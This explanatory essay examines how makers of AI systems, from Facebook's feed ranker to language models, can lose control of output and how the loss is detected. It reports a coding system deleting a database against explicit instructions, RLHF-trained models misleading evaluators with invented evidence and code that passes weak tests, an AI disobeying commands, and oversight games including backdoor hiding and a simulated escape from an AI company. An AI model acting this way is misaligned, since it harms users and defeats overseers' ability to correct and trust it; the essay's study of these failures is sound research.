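# How an AI's maker can lose control of its output, and how the loss can be detected

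## The claim and the systems it is about

The maker of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the company that trains it and decides how it runs. The system's output is whatever it produces, such as a ranking of posts, an answer to a question, or an action on a computer. A maker has lost control when it can no longer bring that output into line with one of its goals. In December 2021 the economist Anton Korinek gave a reason to expect this to happen more often as AI improves. In *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*, an article for the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, he argued that systems that outdo people at a task also become too complex for people to understand. "As a result," he concluded, "an AI's creator may lose control of the AI's output."

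Korinek was responding to the Facebook Files, a Wall Street Journal series from September 2021 based on internal documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. RealClearInvestigations' *Facebook Files, Pt. 1* (2021) relayed the Journal's central finding that the company knew in detail how its platforms caused harm and repeatedly did not fix the problems. Korinek also concluded from the series that even the chief executive's goals might not determine what the platform showed. He proposed a federal regulator, an AI Control Council, that would fund research on control and have the power to audit and restrict advanced systems.

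### How a recommender system works

Facebook's feed is a recommender system, which predicts what each user will respond to and orders posts by those predictions. Facebook's parent company, Meta, describes the steps in *Facebook Feed AI system*, a page it updated in June 2026. The system gathers new posts from the user's friends, groups and followed pages, leaving out those Meta has flagged as breaking its rules. A small, fast model narrows these to about 500. Further models estimate how the user would react to each post, for instance by scrolling past it or clicking through to a link. The system combines these estimates into one score per post and shows the highest-scoring posts first. In its general account of feed ranking, Meta says it uses over 100 prediction models, which draw on thousands of signals, such as how often the user interacts with a given friend.

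Meta's model predicts what a particular user will like using parameters, which are numbers inside the model set by training. Nobody at Meta writes these predictions by hand. *InTune* (2023) describes the training procedure for recommenders. A computer takes a batch of past cases, each pairing a situation with what the user then did. The model makes its predictions, and the computer measures the error and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It then moves on to the next batch. The training objective is the quantity that this procedure pushes down or up. Here it is the accuracy of predictions about clicks, comments and similar actions, and it does not include whether a post is true.

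Korinek says Facebook used a type of model called a Deep Learning Recommendation Model (DLRM). Facebook researchers had published a version of it in *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems* (Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019), and *Learning to Collide* (2022) describes that version as representative of what Facebook ran in production. Korinek puts Facebook's model at about 12 trillion parameters, which he says made it the largest neural network in the world at the time. That number is a poor measure of how hard the system is to understand, because most of the parameters in such a model are in embedding tables, which are lookup tables with a list of numbers for every user, page or other item. *Two-dimensional Sparse Parallelism for Large Scale Deep Learning Recommendation Model Training* (2025) cites an advertising recommender of 3.2 trillion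 parameters with over 98 percent of them in the tables. That leaves less than 64 billion for the network that combines the entries, and *Embedding Compression in Recommender Systems* (2024), a survey, describes such networks as relatively shallow. The system as a whole is still not transparent, because the table entries are learned numbers without labels.

The final score is simpler than the predictions behind it. X, the social network that used to be Twitter, publishes code for its feed, and the documentation of the May 2026 release gives the formula:

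final score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

P(action) is the model's estimate of the probability that the user will take a given action, such as liking, replying to or reposting the post. The weight sets how much that action counts. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights.

In an invented example, a model gives one post a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply, and gives a second post a 4 percent chance of a like and a 3 percent chance of a reply. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10, the first post scores 0.20 and the second 0.34, so the second ranks higher. If the weight on replies is cut to 2, the scores become 0.12 and 0.10, and the first post ranks higher, although nobody has retrained the model or looked at either post.

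People used to set more of this by hand. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023) recounts in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that in 2010 Facebook's engineers chose the whole ranking formula, including how much a photo should count relative to a text post. Facebook later used machine learning to make such judgements, which left the engineers with fewer settings to adjust, chiefly the weights on each kind of interaction. X has gone further. Its engineers say they have removed "every single hand-engineered feature", and a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, now makes the predictions.

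### How a language model works

A language model begins as a neural network that predicts text. Engineers collect a huge amount of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the computer corrects the parameters much as it does in a recommender. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions, so the maker trains it further, usually with sample answers first and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, a scoring method gives each attempt a reward, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores can come from human raters, from a second model that imitates those raters, or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs.

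The model builds its answer one token at a time, typically with some randomness in the choice, so the same question can yield different answers. Before each conversation, the maker places a system prompt, which contains written instructions about such things as tone, role and forbidden subjects. The model processes the prompt as more text, and the prompt works only as far as training has made the model follow instructions. A ranking weight is more dependable in this one respect, because doubling it always doubles its term of the score.

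So no one writes the individual outputs in either kind of system. The maker instead has levers, meaning anything it can change to alter the output.

| Lever | Recommender system | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which records of user behaviour to learn from | Which texts and sample answers to learn from |
| Training objective | Which reaction to predict: clicks, comments, watch time, survey answers | Which answers or actions earn reward |
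| Settings after training | Weights on each predicted action; rules for variety | System prompt; which tools the model may use |
| Filters | Removing posts or ranking them lower | Blocking requests or answers |
| Withdrawal | Return to an older model or a chronological feed; shutdown | Return to an older model; shutdown |

Some of a maker's controls over its system are powerful. Narayanan writes that YouTube once ranked videos by the likelihood of a click, and misleading thumbnails spread across the site. In 2012 the company changed the objective to expected watch time. The other effects of such a change are harder to predict.

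### The argument, step by step

Korinek's reasoning takes up only a few sentences. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. The system does its task better than human experts.
2. Its complexity makes its workings opaque: people cannot explain how it reaches its outputs well enough to foresee them.
3. A maker who can neither judge nor explain the outputs cannot foresee or correct them.
4. So the maker may lose control of the output.

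Narayanan states the first, the second and the conclusion. He writes confidently that Facebook's model predicts engagement "better than a team of human experts ever could", though he cites no test. He is probably right, if only because no team could rank posts for billions of people. But the advantage is modest. By his figures, users engage with fewer than 1 percent of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5 percent on TikTok. He attributes this to people being hard to predict, and finds that the systems are far more accurate about crowds than about individuals.

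The argument depends mostly on premise 3, much of which the reader has to supply. Korinek comes closest to stating it when he says that people can, with effort, explain a particular decision of a neural network but cannot foresee all its possible decisions. This addresses foresight but not correction. A maker who failed to predict a bad output may still recognize it as bad and adjust the system until it stops, as people do with many things they do not understand. Correction becomes much harder when the maker also cannot tell good output from bad. This is presumably why expert performance matters, since experts have nothing better to check the system's answers against if those answers are better than their own.

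In his essay, Narayanan more or less rejects premise 2 but keeps the conclusion. He argues that recommendation algorithms are simple to understand, but that engineers have very little control over their effects. Those effects arise from the algorithm together with millions of users and creators who adapt to it, and small adjustments can have very uneven results. In his simulation, a 10 percent cut in the chance that users see a post barely changed how far it spread, while a 20 percent cut reduced its reach tenfold. The disagreement is partly about words. Narayanan means that people can understand what the algorithm is meant to do and what goes into it, while Korinek means that they cannot trace how a network of this size arrives at its answers, and both can be true. But Narayanan also identifies a way to lose control that does not depend on opacity.

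The premises also seem too weak to support the conclusion by themselves. Korinek's list of superhuman systems includes AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind. It beats the experts, and its network is no easier to understand than Facebook's, but he reports no loss of control over it. This is probably because DeepMind wanted the program to win at Go and trained it to do that. Facebook wanted various things but trained its system on engagement, a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Korinek knows this, since he introduces the control problem with King Midas, who got the one thing he wished for and lost everything else he cared about. But he leaves the point out of his sentence about creators losing control, and including it would make the argument much stronger.

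### Direct and social control

Korinek distinguishes two kinds of control over an AI system. Direct control concerns whether the system does what the company running it wants, and social control concerns whether the system, even an obedient one, acts in line with society's norms. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, recast these as direct and social alignment and illustrated them with two stories. In both, a man called Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network, and political polarisation rises. In the first story, Mark is dismayed. He gave the system too narrow a goal and got something he did not want, so direct control has failed. In the second, he learns of the polarisation and does not change course. The system is doing the job he gave it, so the failure is one of social control. The stories differ only in what Mark wants. The code and the output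 are the same in both, so nobody can tell from the feed which kind of control has failed.

This limits what the Facebook Files can prove. When a maker loses control of its AI's output, direct control has failed, but Korinek places most of the problems in the Files on the social side, because Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, seems to have put engagement ahead of the common good. When he discusses direct control, Korinek cites one Facebook case, the company's struggle to promote COVID-19 vaccines in 2021. The 2018 feed change arguably belongs there too, because Facebook hoped it would encourage meaningful interaction and it promoted outrage instead.

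### Three failures of weak systems

Korinek also cites three systems from other companies as evidence of lost direct control: a résumé screener at Amazon, a photo labeller at Google and a chatbot at Microsoft. He describes each in a single clause. His argument is about systems that outperform people, so it is worth checking whether any of these did.

Amazon's recruiting tool did not come close to outperforming human recruiters. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that a team had been building the tool since 2014, using 500 models that learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers neutralised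 those terms but could not rule out that the models would discriminate in other ways. This fits the worry about opacity. But the tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Amazon gave up on it when the results came back "almost at random".

Google's case is less clear-cut, since Korinek counts image classification among the superhuman skills. Google Photos came out in May 2015, and a couple of months later a software developer, Jacky Alciné, found that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. Two former employees told The New York Times, for *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023), that the training data had too few photos of Black people and that too few staff had tried the feature before launch. A classifier can be more accurate than people on average and still make mistakes that no person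 would, and this mistake was obvious to the first person who saw it. Google stopped the offensive output by blocking the label, which also prevented the app from labelling gorillas correctly. When the Times tested the app eight years later, it still could not find gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys.

Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, talked with young Americans on Twitter in March 2016. Fortune (2016) described it at launch as a research project that might never become a product, and it was no better than people at small talk. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) reports that the developers had built in filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot. Within 24 hours, a group of users had found a weakness that the tests had missed, Tay was posting abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. Microsoft failed to foresee this output because it failed to foresee how hostile users would behave,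 which would have been hard to predict even if the chatbot's workings had been fully understood.

Makers can therefore lose direct control of systems that are worse than people at their tasks, so Korinek's argument cannot fully explain how control is lost. Thin or skewed training data, too little testing and hostile users are enough to cause it. These failures were easy to recognise. People could see that Tay's tweets or Google's labels were wrong without understanding neural networks, and once the companies saw it, they could stop the output, though only crudely. If Korinek is right about stronger systems, the failures to worry about are those the maker would see but not recognise as failures.

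## What it means for a maker to control an AI's output

Microsoft could take its chatbot Tay offline within a day, but it could not make Tay pleasant. A useful definition of control therefore has to allow for a maker who controls an AI's output for one purpose but not for another.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls whether they win the lottery, because nobody can win reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise either, because it happens whatever people do. Similarly, if users of an AI-run feed would have seen plenty of local news anyway, the local news they see doesn't prove that the company controls the feed.

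For the maker of an AI system, the definition must also cover time and side effects. A correction to Tay that took ten years would have been useless, and Google got rid of its offensive label only by giving up the correct one. So a maker controls its system's output if it can set a goal for the output and bring the output to that goal reliably, in acceptable time and without unacceptable side effects. The maker has lost control when it can no longer do this for some goal, whether temporarily or permanently. Chin and colleagues point out that someone can be in control of one goal and not of another, even where one is part of the other, so asking whether a company has lost control requires naming the goal.

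### Four requirements

Suppose a company runs a feed and wants local news to make up 10 percent of the posts users see each day, give or take 2 percentage points. It would do this mainly by adjusting the weight on local news in the ranking formula. Chin and colleagues list four things the company would need.

The maker must be able to set the goal and change it. This fails if two departments can't agree on what share of stories should be local, or if they settle on 60 percent when there are too few local stories to reach it. It also fails if a flood hits one region and people there need far more local news, but nobody has the authority to change the target.

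The company also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Staff measure the share of local news, choose a new weight, apply it and measure again. Sensing fails if the software that labels posts misses local news in Spanish, or if the figures arrive a month late. Deciding fails if staff see the share fall but argue until a correction would no longer matter. Intervening fails if an engineer changes the weight in a version of the ranking model that few users still get.

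The cyberneticist Ross Ashby argued in 1956 that a regulator needs enough different responses to meet the disturbances it faces, which he called requisite variety. If local news has fallen to 2 percent in one town and risen to 20 percent in another, a single national weight cannot correct both, but a separate weight for each town could. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. By that distinction, a company still lacks requisite variety if its engineers could set weights by town but its rules forbid it.

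Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goal of the whole. If the ranking team's bonuses depend on how long users spend on the feed, the team may retrain the model in ways that undo the weight on local news. Publishers may present celebrity gossip as local news to benefit from the weight. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a delivery company pays drivers for scanning parcels at the right address, and a driver scans each parcel there but keeps it. The company is not in full control, even though the driver is. Tighter rules would help, but Chin and colleagues note that enforcing alignment usually leaves the parts less room to respond to surprises.

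Chin and colleagues admit that the four requirements overlap. They cite the Challenger disaster of 1986, in which a rubber seal failed on a cold morning. One can say that the seal lacked the capacity to deal with cold, or that NASA's goal of launching on schedule conflicted with its goal of launching safely. The list is more useful for deciding where to look for failures than for sorting them into types.

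### How safety engineers trace a loss of control

Safety engineers have used the control loop for decades to work out how accidents happen. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies one of their methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to AI. An analyst describes the system as a controller that sends commands to a process through an actuator and learns about the process through a sensor. In the feed, the controller is the staff in charge, the process is the ranking system together with its users, the actuator is the software that applies new weights, and the sensor is the dashboard. The staff also have a process model, which is their beliefs about how the feed works. The analyst sets out safety constraints, the limits the system must stay within. The controller has lost control once the system goes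 outside them.

A command can be unsafe in four ways. Suppose the feed has an emergency control that hides all posts about a disputed story. Staff can fail to use it when they should, use it on a true story, use it after the story has spread, or leave it on for a month. Barrett and colleagues expect bad timing and wrong duration to be especially hard to avoid with AI, because the system may act much faster than the people supervising it. Supervisors who are too slow to react have to predict instead, and may predict badly.

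*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a 2026 application of the same method, asks where in the loop things went wrong. Its list of scenarios has four entries:

- The controller gets correct feedback and still gives an unsafe command.
- The feedback is false, corrupted or late, and the unsafe command follows from it.
- The controller gives the right command, but it never takes effect.
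- The command arrives, and the process does not respond as expected.

The last case is the only one in which the fault must lie in the process, and so possibly in the AI. An AI could also falsify the feedback, a possibility Barrett and colleagues take seriously, but a broken dashboard can have the same effect. If the fault is in the company's reporting, retraining the model will be expensive and won't fix it.

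Barrett and colleagues also draw on the observation of Nancy Leveson, the engineer whose work the method comes from, that controls decay while nothing is going wrong. People relax checks that never seem to catch anything, and their picture of the system goes out of date as the system changes. Eventually some event exposes the weakness, and people blame that event alone, though control may have been lost months earlier. Control is an ability, and bad output is only evidence that the ability is missing. A feed can show 10 percent local news by luck long after its staff have lost the ability to make it do so.

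STPA is narrower than the definition above in one respect and wider in another. It is narrower because it concerns limits that a system must not cross, and a feed with too little local news is disappointing but not really a hazard. It is wider because Barrett and colleagues count it as a control failure when people see that a system should go offline but leave it running to protect their revenue. The definition above excludes that case, since a company that could act but is unwilling to still has the ability.

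### What the levers can reach

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, separates two properties that the word "control" covers: which outputs a system's controls can produce (controllability) and what an observer can infer from measurements of the system (observability).

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) adapts the concept of controllability to models that produce text and images. An output is reachable from a given starting point, such as the opening of a conversation, if some sequence of inputs leads to it. A model is controllable on a set of outputs if every output in the set is reachable from every starting point. Requiring an exact value on a continuous scale would be too strict, so the paper allows a tolerance.

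A maker whose system gives random outputs also has to say how often it wants to succeed. Let u be a setting of the levers, X(u) the output that results, h the measurement applied to it, g the goal, γ the tolerance and q the required probability. The goal is reachable if there is some u for which

P(|h(X(u)) − g| ≤ γ) ≥ q

For the local-news feed, g is 10 percent and γ is 2 percentage points. Suppose the company can choose among three weights, and the daily share of local news follows a bell curve whose average depends on the weight. With the heaviest weight, changes in the supply of local stories also have a larger effect on that share.

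| Weight | Average share | Standard deviation | Days between 8 and 12 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1 point | Almost none |
| 2 | 9% | 1 point | 84% |
| 3 | 10% | 3 points | About 50% |

Weight 2 reaches the goal if the company requires success on 80 percent of days, but none of the three weights does if it requires 90 percent. Weight 3 gets the average exactly right but fails on every other day, so a company that looked only at monthly averages would pick the worse setting.

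Whether a goal is reachable also depends on the starting point. Suppose that in the week of a national election all three averages fall by 3 points. Weight 2 then succeeds on about 2 percent of days and weight 3 on about 32 percent. The goal is now unreachable, though it is reachable in an ordinary week, so the feed is not controllable for this goal under the strict definition. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a looser standard, which requires success from at least a fraction 1 − λ of starting points. If one week in 52 is like this, the feed meets that standard with λ set at 0.02.

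Real makers do not have such a table, but they can estimate one by experiment. Cheng and colleagues divide the range of possible outputs into N cells, ignore cells that the outputs hit with a probability below p, and accept a chance δ of missing a cell that matters. They prove that m independent samples are enough if

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

With 10 cells and both p and δ at 5 percent, this comes to 104 samples. Lowering p to 1 percent raises the number to 528. The proof assumes nothing about the model's internals except that the measured quantity is bounded. This counts against the argument that opacity leads to loss of control, because people can find out which outputs their controls can produce even in a system that nobody understands.

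The guarantee covers only the kinds of input and starting point that the testers sampled, and the dangerous cases may lie outside that sample. The test also counts an output as reachable if it turns up only now and then, whereas a maker wants a setting that produces it dependably. With p at 5 percent, the test would count all six faces of a fair die as reachable, although no input affects the roll. Even by this lenient standard, Cheng and colleagues found that models were rarely controllable on simple tasks. But they worked mainly with prompts, and a maker has stronger means of control, above all retraining.

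### What the measurements reveal

A system is observable if someone can work out its hidden condition from the record of inputs and measurements. When the outputs are random, two conditions are indistinguishable if they produce the same measurements equally often.

The feed company's dashboard shows the share of posts that its software labels as local news. Suppose the true share is 10 percent, and the software catches 90 percent of local posts and wrongly labels 1 percent of the others. The dashboard shows 9.9 percent. Now suppose publishers learn to imitate local news, so that the software wrongly labels 5 percent of the other posts, while the true share drops to 6 percent. The dashboard shows 10.1 percent. Staff can't tell from the dashboard that the share of local news has fallen, and if anything they will think the feed has improved.

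The levers may work perfectly in both cases, but the company lacks a second measurement. A small manual check would be enough. If people checked 1,000 random posts, they would find about 100 local stories in the good case and about 60 in the bad one, a gap several times larger than chance would usually produce. This check works only because a person can recognise local news on sight.

### Prediction, explanation and alignment

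To control an AI's output, a maker needs to predict the part its goal is about and can often remain ignorant of the rest. Someone who writes a chess program that beats them cannot predict its moves, since a person who could would play as well as the program. But they can predict that it will win, and they can make it weaker or have it open every game the same way. If the programmer wanted games that a beginner would enjoy losing, the program's wins would be very little evidence of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, say that control is lost when developers can no longer "reliably predict or steer" a system's behaviour. They add that people who cannot predict a system's actions cannot reliably control those actions, which is too strong, because the programmer can control how the chess program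 opens and how well it plays without predicting each move.

Being able to explain a program is also different from being able to control its output. A program that simulates a die might have ten lines, and its programmer can explain every one of them but can't make the next roll a six. The programmer can control how often sixes come up in the long run by changing a number in the code. Language models also generate words partly at random, and their makers may similarly be able to make insults rare but not rule one out in a particular conversation. Whether that is enough control depends on how much harm a single insult does.

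A trained horse is the opposite case. Riders cannot explain what goes on in a horse's brain, but they steer horses reliably because horse and rider have practised together under many conditions. The control extends about as far as the practice does, so a horse that is obedient in the arena may bolt at its first firework. Because riders don't understand the horse's brain, they have little besides experience to predict where their control will end.

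Uuk and colleagues call a system developer-aligned if it robustly pursues the objectives its developers intend. They consider this alignment sufficient for control but not necessary, since good enough safety measures might contain a system that has other aims.

I doubt that alignment is sufficient for control. In one scenario from Barrett and colleagues, an AI understands the system's intended objectives better than its controller does and refuses a command that would have put the system in a dangerous state. The AI is aligned with the objectives but has disobeyed the order. The refusal may have been right, but a controller who cannot tell a wise refusal from a bad one has lost a means of control. A system might also keep pursuing the objectives its maker intended last year after the maker has changed its mind. If alignment is defined to include accepting correction, Uuk and colleagues are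 right, but mostly by definition.

A maker can choose how much freedom a system has in interpreting its instructions. Uuk and colleagues describe four types of control that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished in 2020. Suppose a maker instructs its chatbot to keep answers short. Under explicit control, the chatbot takes the instruction literally and answers a medical question in three words. Under implicit control, it uses common sense and gives a short answer with the necessary warning. Under what Uuk and colleagues call intention-based control, it works out that the maker wants to save readers time, and writes at length when a short answer would only lead to more questions. Under delegated control, it chooses the length without being instructed, based on what it believes people would approve of.

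Yampolskiy considered literal obedience unsafe, and in some cases impossible, as with the order "Disobey me." At the other end of the scale, the system no longer follows anyone's commands. Moving along the scale reduces one risk and increases the other. Uuk and colleagues therefore reserve "loss of control" for failures of the two middle types. They also deliberately take the developer's perspective. A chatbot that refuses a user's request because its maker trained it to is under the maker's control and, to that extent, outside the user's.

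### A bad week and a permanent loss

Definitions of control vary widely, so an incident may count as a loss of control under one definition but not another. For example, a customer-service chatbot might insult customers for a week, continuing after the company rewrites the system prompt twice and stopping only when the company goes back to an older model on the seventh day.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which supports compliance with the EU's AI Act, describes loss of control as people no longer being able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The company could not reliably direct its chatbot for a week, so the case seems to qualify. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) read the Code the same way, and give the example of a coding system that wiped a company's database after being explicitly told to change nothing. They also quote a bill by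 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, whose definition of loss of control includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming." This definition clearly covers the chatbot case, but it also covers a large share of all software failures involving AI.

The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large group of experts, sets a far higher bar for loss of control. Its 2025 edition required systems to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control." Stix and colleagues noticed that this left unclear whether the definition covers cases where recovery is possible but extremely expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes those cases. As quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), it requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible." *The 2026 Singapore Consensus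 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, keeps the older wording.

The 2025 edition also divided loss of control into passive and active forms, a distinction the House of Lords Library summarised for a debate in January 2026. In the passive form, people stop exercising proper oversight because the system's decisions are too opaque, complex or fast, because they trust the machine too much, or because they feel they must keep up with competitors that are automating. In the active form, the system undermines human control, either because somebody designed it to or because it has come to pursue aims its developers did not intend. Korinek's argument about complexity is mostly about the passive form and does not require an AI that resists control.

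Stix and colleagues went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate the damage in money. They propose three degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. A bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. A strict loss of control is permanent and has the most severe outcomes possible, such as human extinction. The border between deviation and bounded loss is about $1.4 billion in damage, the US government's threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.

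| Definition | The chatbot's bad week | Control regained at enormous cost | Control never regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chin and colleagues | Loss, for that goal | Loss | Loss |
| Uuk and colleagues | Loss, if the maker could neither predict nor steer | Loss | Loss |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably a loss | Loss | Loss |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | No loss | Unclear | Loss |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No loss | Loss | Loss |
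| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | Bounded loss | Strict loss, if also maximally severe |

The degrees are useful, but the chart behind them is weaker than it looks. Its axes are severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. Stix and colleagues use the same estimate of economic damage for both, so the chart cannot show a case that is mild and permanent, or severe and brief. One such case is Google's blocked gorilla label, a lasting failure to reach one small goal. Judged by economic damage, it would count as a deviation however long it lasted.

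Emergency planners have good reason to prefer the narrow definitions. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts the 2026 wording because catastrophes need a different kind of response from ordinary failures, and Stix and colleagues worry that calling every mishap a loss of control would raise false alarms. But the narrow definitions apply too late for detection, because a company that waited until control was extremely hard to regain would miss the weeks when regaining it was easy. It makes more sense to use the broad definition and say each time which goal the maker lost, for how long, and with what consequences.

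### Edward Lee's objection

All these definitions assume that there was some control to lose. The engineer Edward Lee denies this in *Are We Losing Control?* (2021): "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He rejects what he calls digital creationism, the belief that technology comes from deliberate top-down design. He sees software engineers as more like agents of mutation in an evolutionary process. In his view, their tools and the code they inherit shape the product more than their decisions do, and the culture they release it into determines whether it survives. He cites the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that the sea fashions fishing boats, because boatbuilders copy only the ones that come back. Lee suggests that teenagers may have fashioned Facebook more than its engineers did. Facebook changes its users, who then change Facebook, so every attempt to steer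 it also changes the conditions for steering it.

Much of this is right, and it fits Narayanan's point that the effects of a ranking algorithm depend on how millions of people adapt to it. But Lee mainly disputes the idea that some "we" directs the course of technology as a whole. A company may be unable to control what social media does to a culture but still able to set the share of local news in its feed. Lee also concedes at the end that gentle nudges can redirect even a supertanker. If the nudges reliably bring the ship to the intended port, the crew controls it by any definition given here. Chin and colleagues make a similar reply to two other sceptics, Watson and Brezovec, who propose replacing control with interventions that suit a system's own logic. To Chin and colleagues, this looks very much like a form of control.

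Lee has a point about the word "lose." Amazon never had a recruiting tool that rated applicants fairly, so strictly speaking it lacked control over that goal rather than losing it. The distinction would have made no difference to applicants, but it matters for detecting the problem. When a maker loses control it once had, its earlier good output can be compared with its present output, and a change may reveal the loss. If it never had control, there is no such change to find, and the bad output may look like the way the system has always worked.

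## When the system outperforms the experts who would check it

Korinek's argument starts from a system that does its task better than human experts. Scientists were already disputing what such a system means for its maker in 1960, when the best example was a program that played checkers. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an essay in *Science* by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, explains how such a program works. The program scores each possible move by weighting such things as the value and mobility of the pieces. From time to time it stops playing, works out which weights would have fitted its won games better than its lost ones, and then plays with those. After 10 to 20 hours, the checkers program could beat the man who had written it. Wiener concluded that such machines escape "the completely effective control of the man who has made them."

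Wiener worried more about time. He accepted that people might eventually understand anything a machine does, but thought the machine might finish long before then. In one of his examples, a bottle factory runs on a program that maximises production, and the owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have stopped the factory on any day but didn't know it was necessary. Wiener compared people in this position to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall because they cannot feel where their limbs are.

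Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied in Science that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, barring malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel does not seem to have changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in his comments on *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981) he still preferred an earlier paper in which Wiener had foreseen no great harm from computers.

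Samuel was right that his program played to win because he wrote it to win. But a programmer's instructions also have consequences that the programmer has never thought of. The winning weights followed from Samuel's rules and the record of games, but he couldn't work them out in his head, so he needed the program to learn them. The glut of bottles likewise follows from an instruction that somebody gave. Wiener agreed that purposes come from people, which is why he told them to be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" was the one they wanted.

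The checkers program and AlphaGo are poor examples of lost control, because their makers wanted them to win and could see whether they had. The bottle factory supports Wiener's argument much better, since its owner could not quickly tell whether the output was good.

Superior performance can weaken a maker's control in three ways. Experts may be unable to tell the system's good outputs from its bad ones. They may stop overriding it because their changes usually make the results worse. The system may also produce too many outputs, or produce them too fast, for anyone to review.

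### Telling good output from bad

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how human evaluators are affected when a maker trains a model to win their approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers knew which answers and programs were correct because people without a time limit had settled the questions and written about 34 tests for each program.

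For the questions, they tried one reward that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and another that imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had written only two or three simple tests each. Then 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

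| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. In the worst case, the evaluators were less accurate than random guessing. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort does not explain their errors. But the trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote. One of these passed only 27 percent of the full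 set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent, but the evaluator could easily find the error in it.

These models were small and did not outperform experts, and the evaluators lacked time more than knowledge, so the experiment does not confirm Korinek's first premise. It suggests that a system can get past its checkers without being better than they are, if training rewards it for passing a weak check. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and those models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when their answers were wrong.

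Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, looked at the gap in ability directly, with AI models in both roles. One model, the Guard, tries to stop another, the Houdini, from getting away with something. They played four games: a judge listening to two debaters, the party game Mafia, a search for backdoors (hidden malicious behaviour) in code, and a simulated escape from an AI company. The researchers rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, where E_G is the Guard's rating in the game and E_H the Houdini's:

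P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. If the Houdini's rating in the game is 400 points higher, the Guard wins about once in 11. But general ability affects skill in each game differently, so Engels and colleagues estimated the relation for each one. They also allowed for intermediate overseers, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which, if it passes, checks a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so if each of four steps works 80 percent of the time, the whole chain works only 41 percent of the time. They calculated that with a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps, oversight would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in the debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent with backdoors and 9.4 percent in the escape game. The rates fall as the gap widens.

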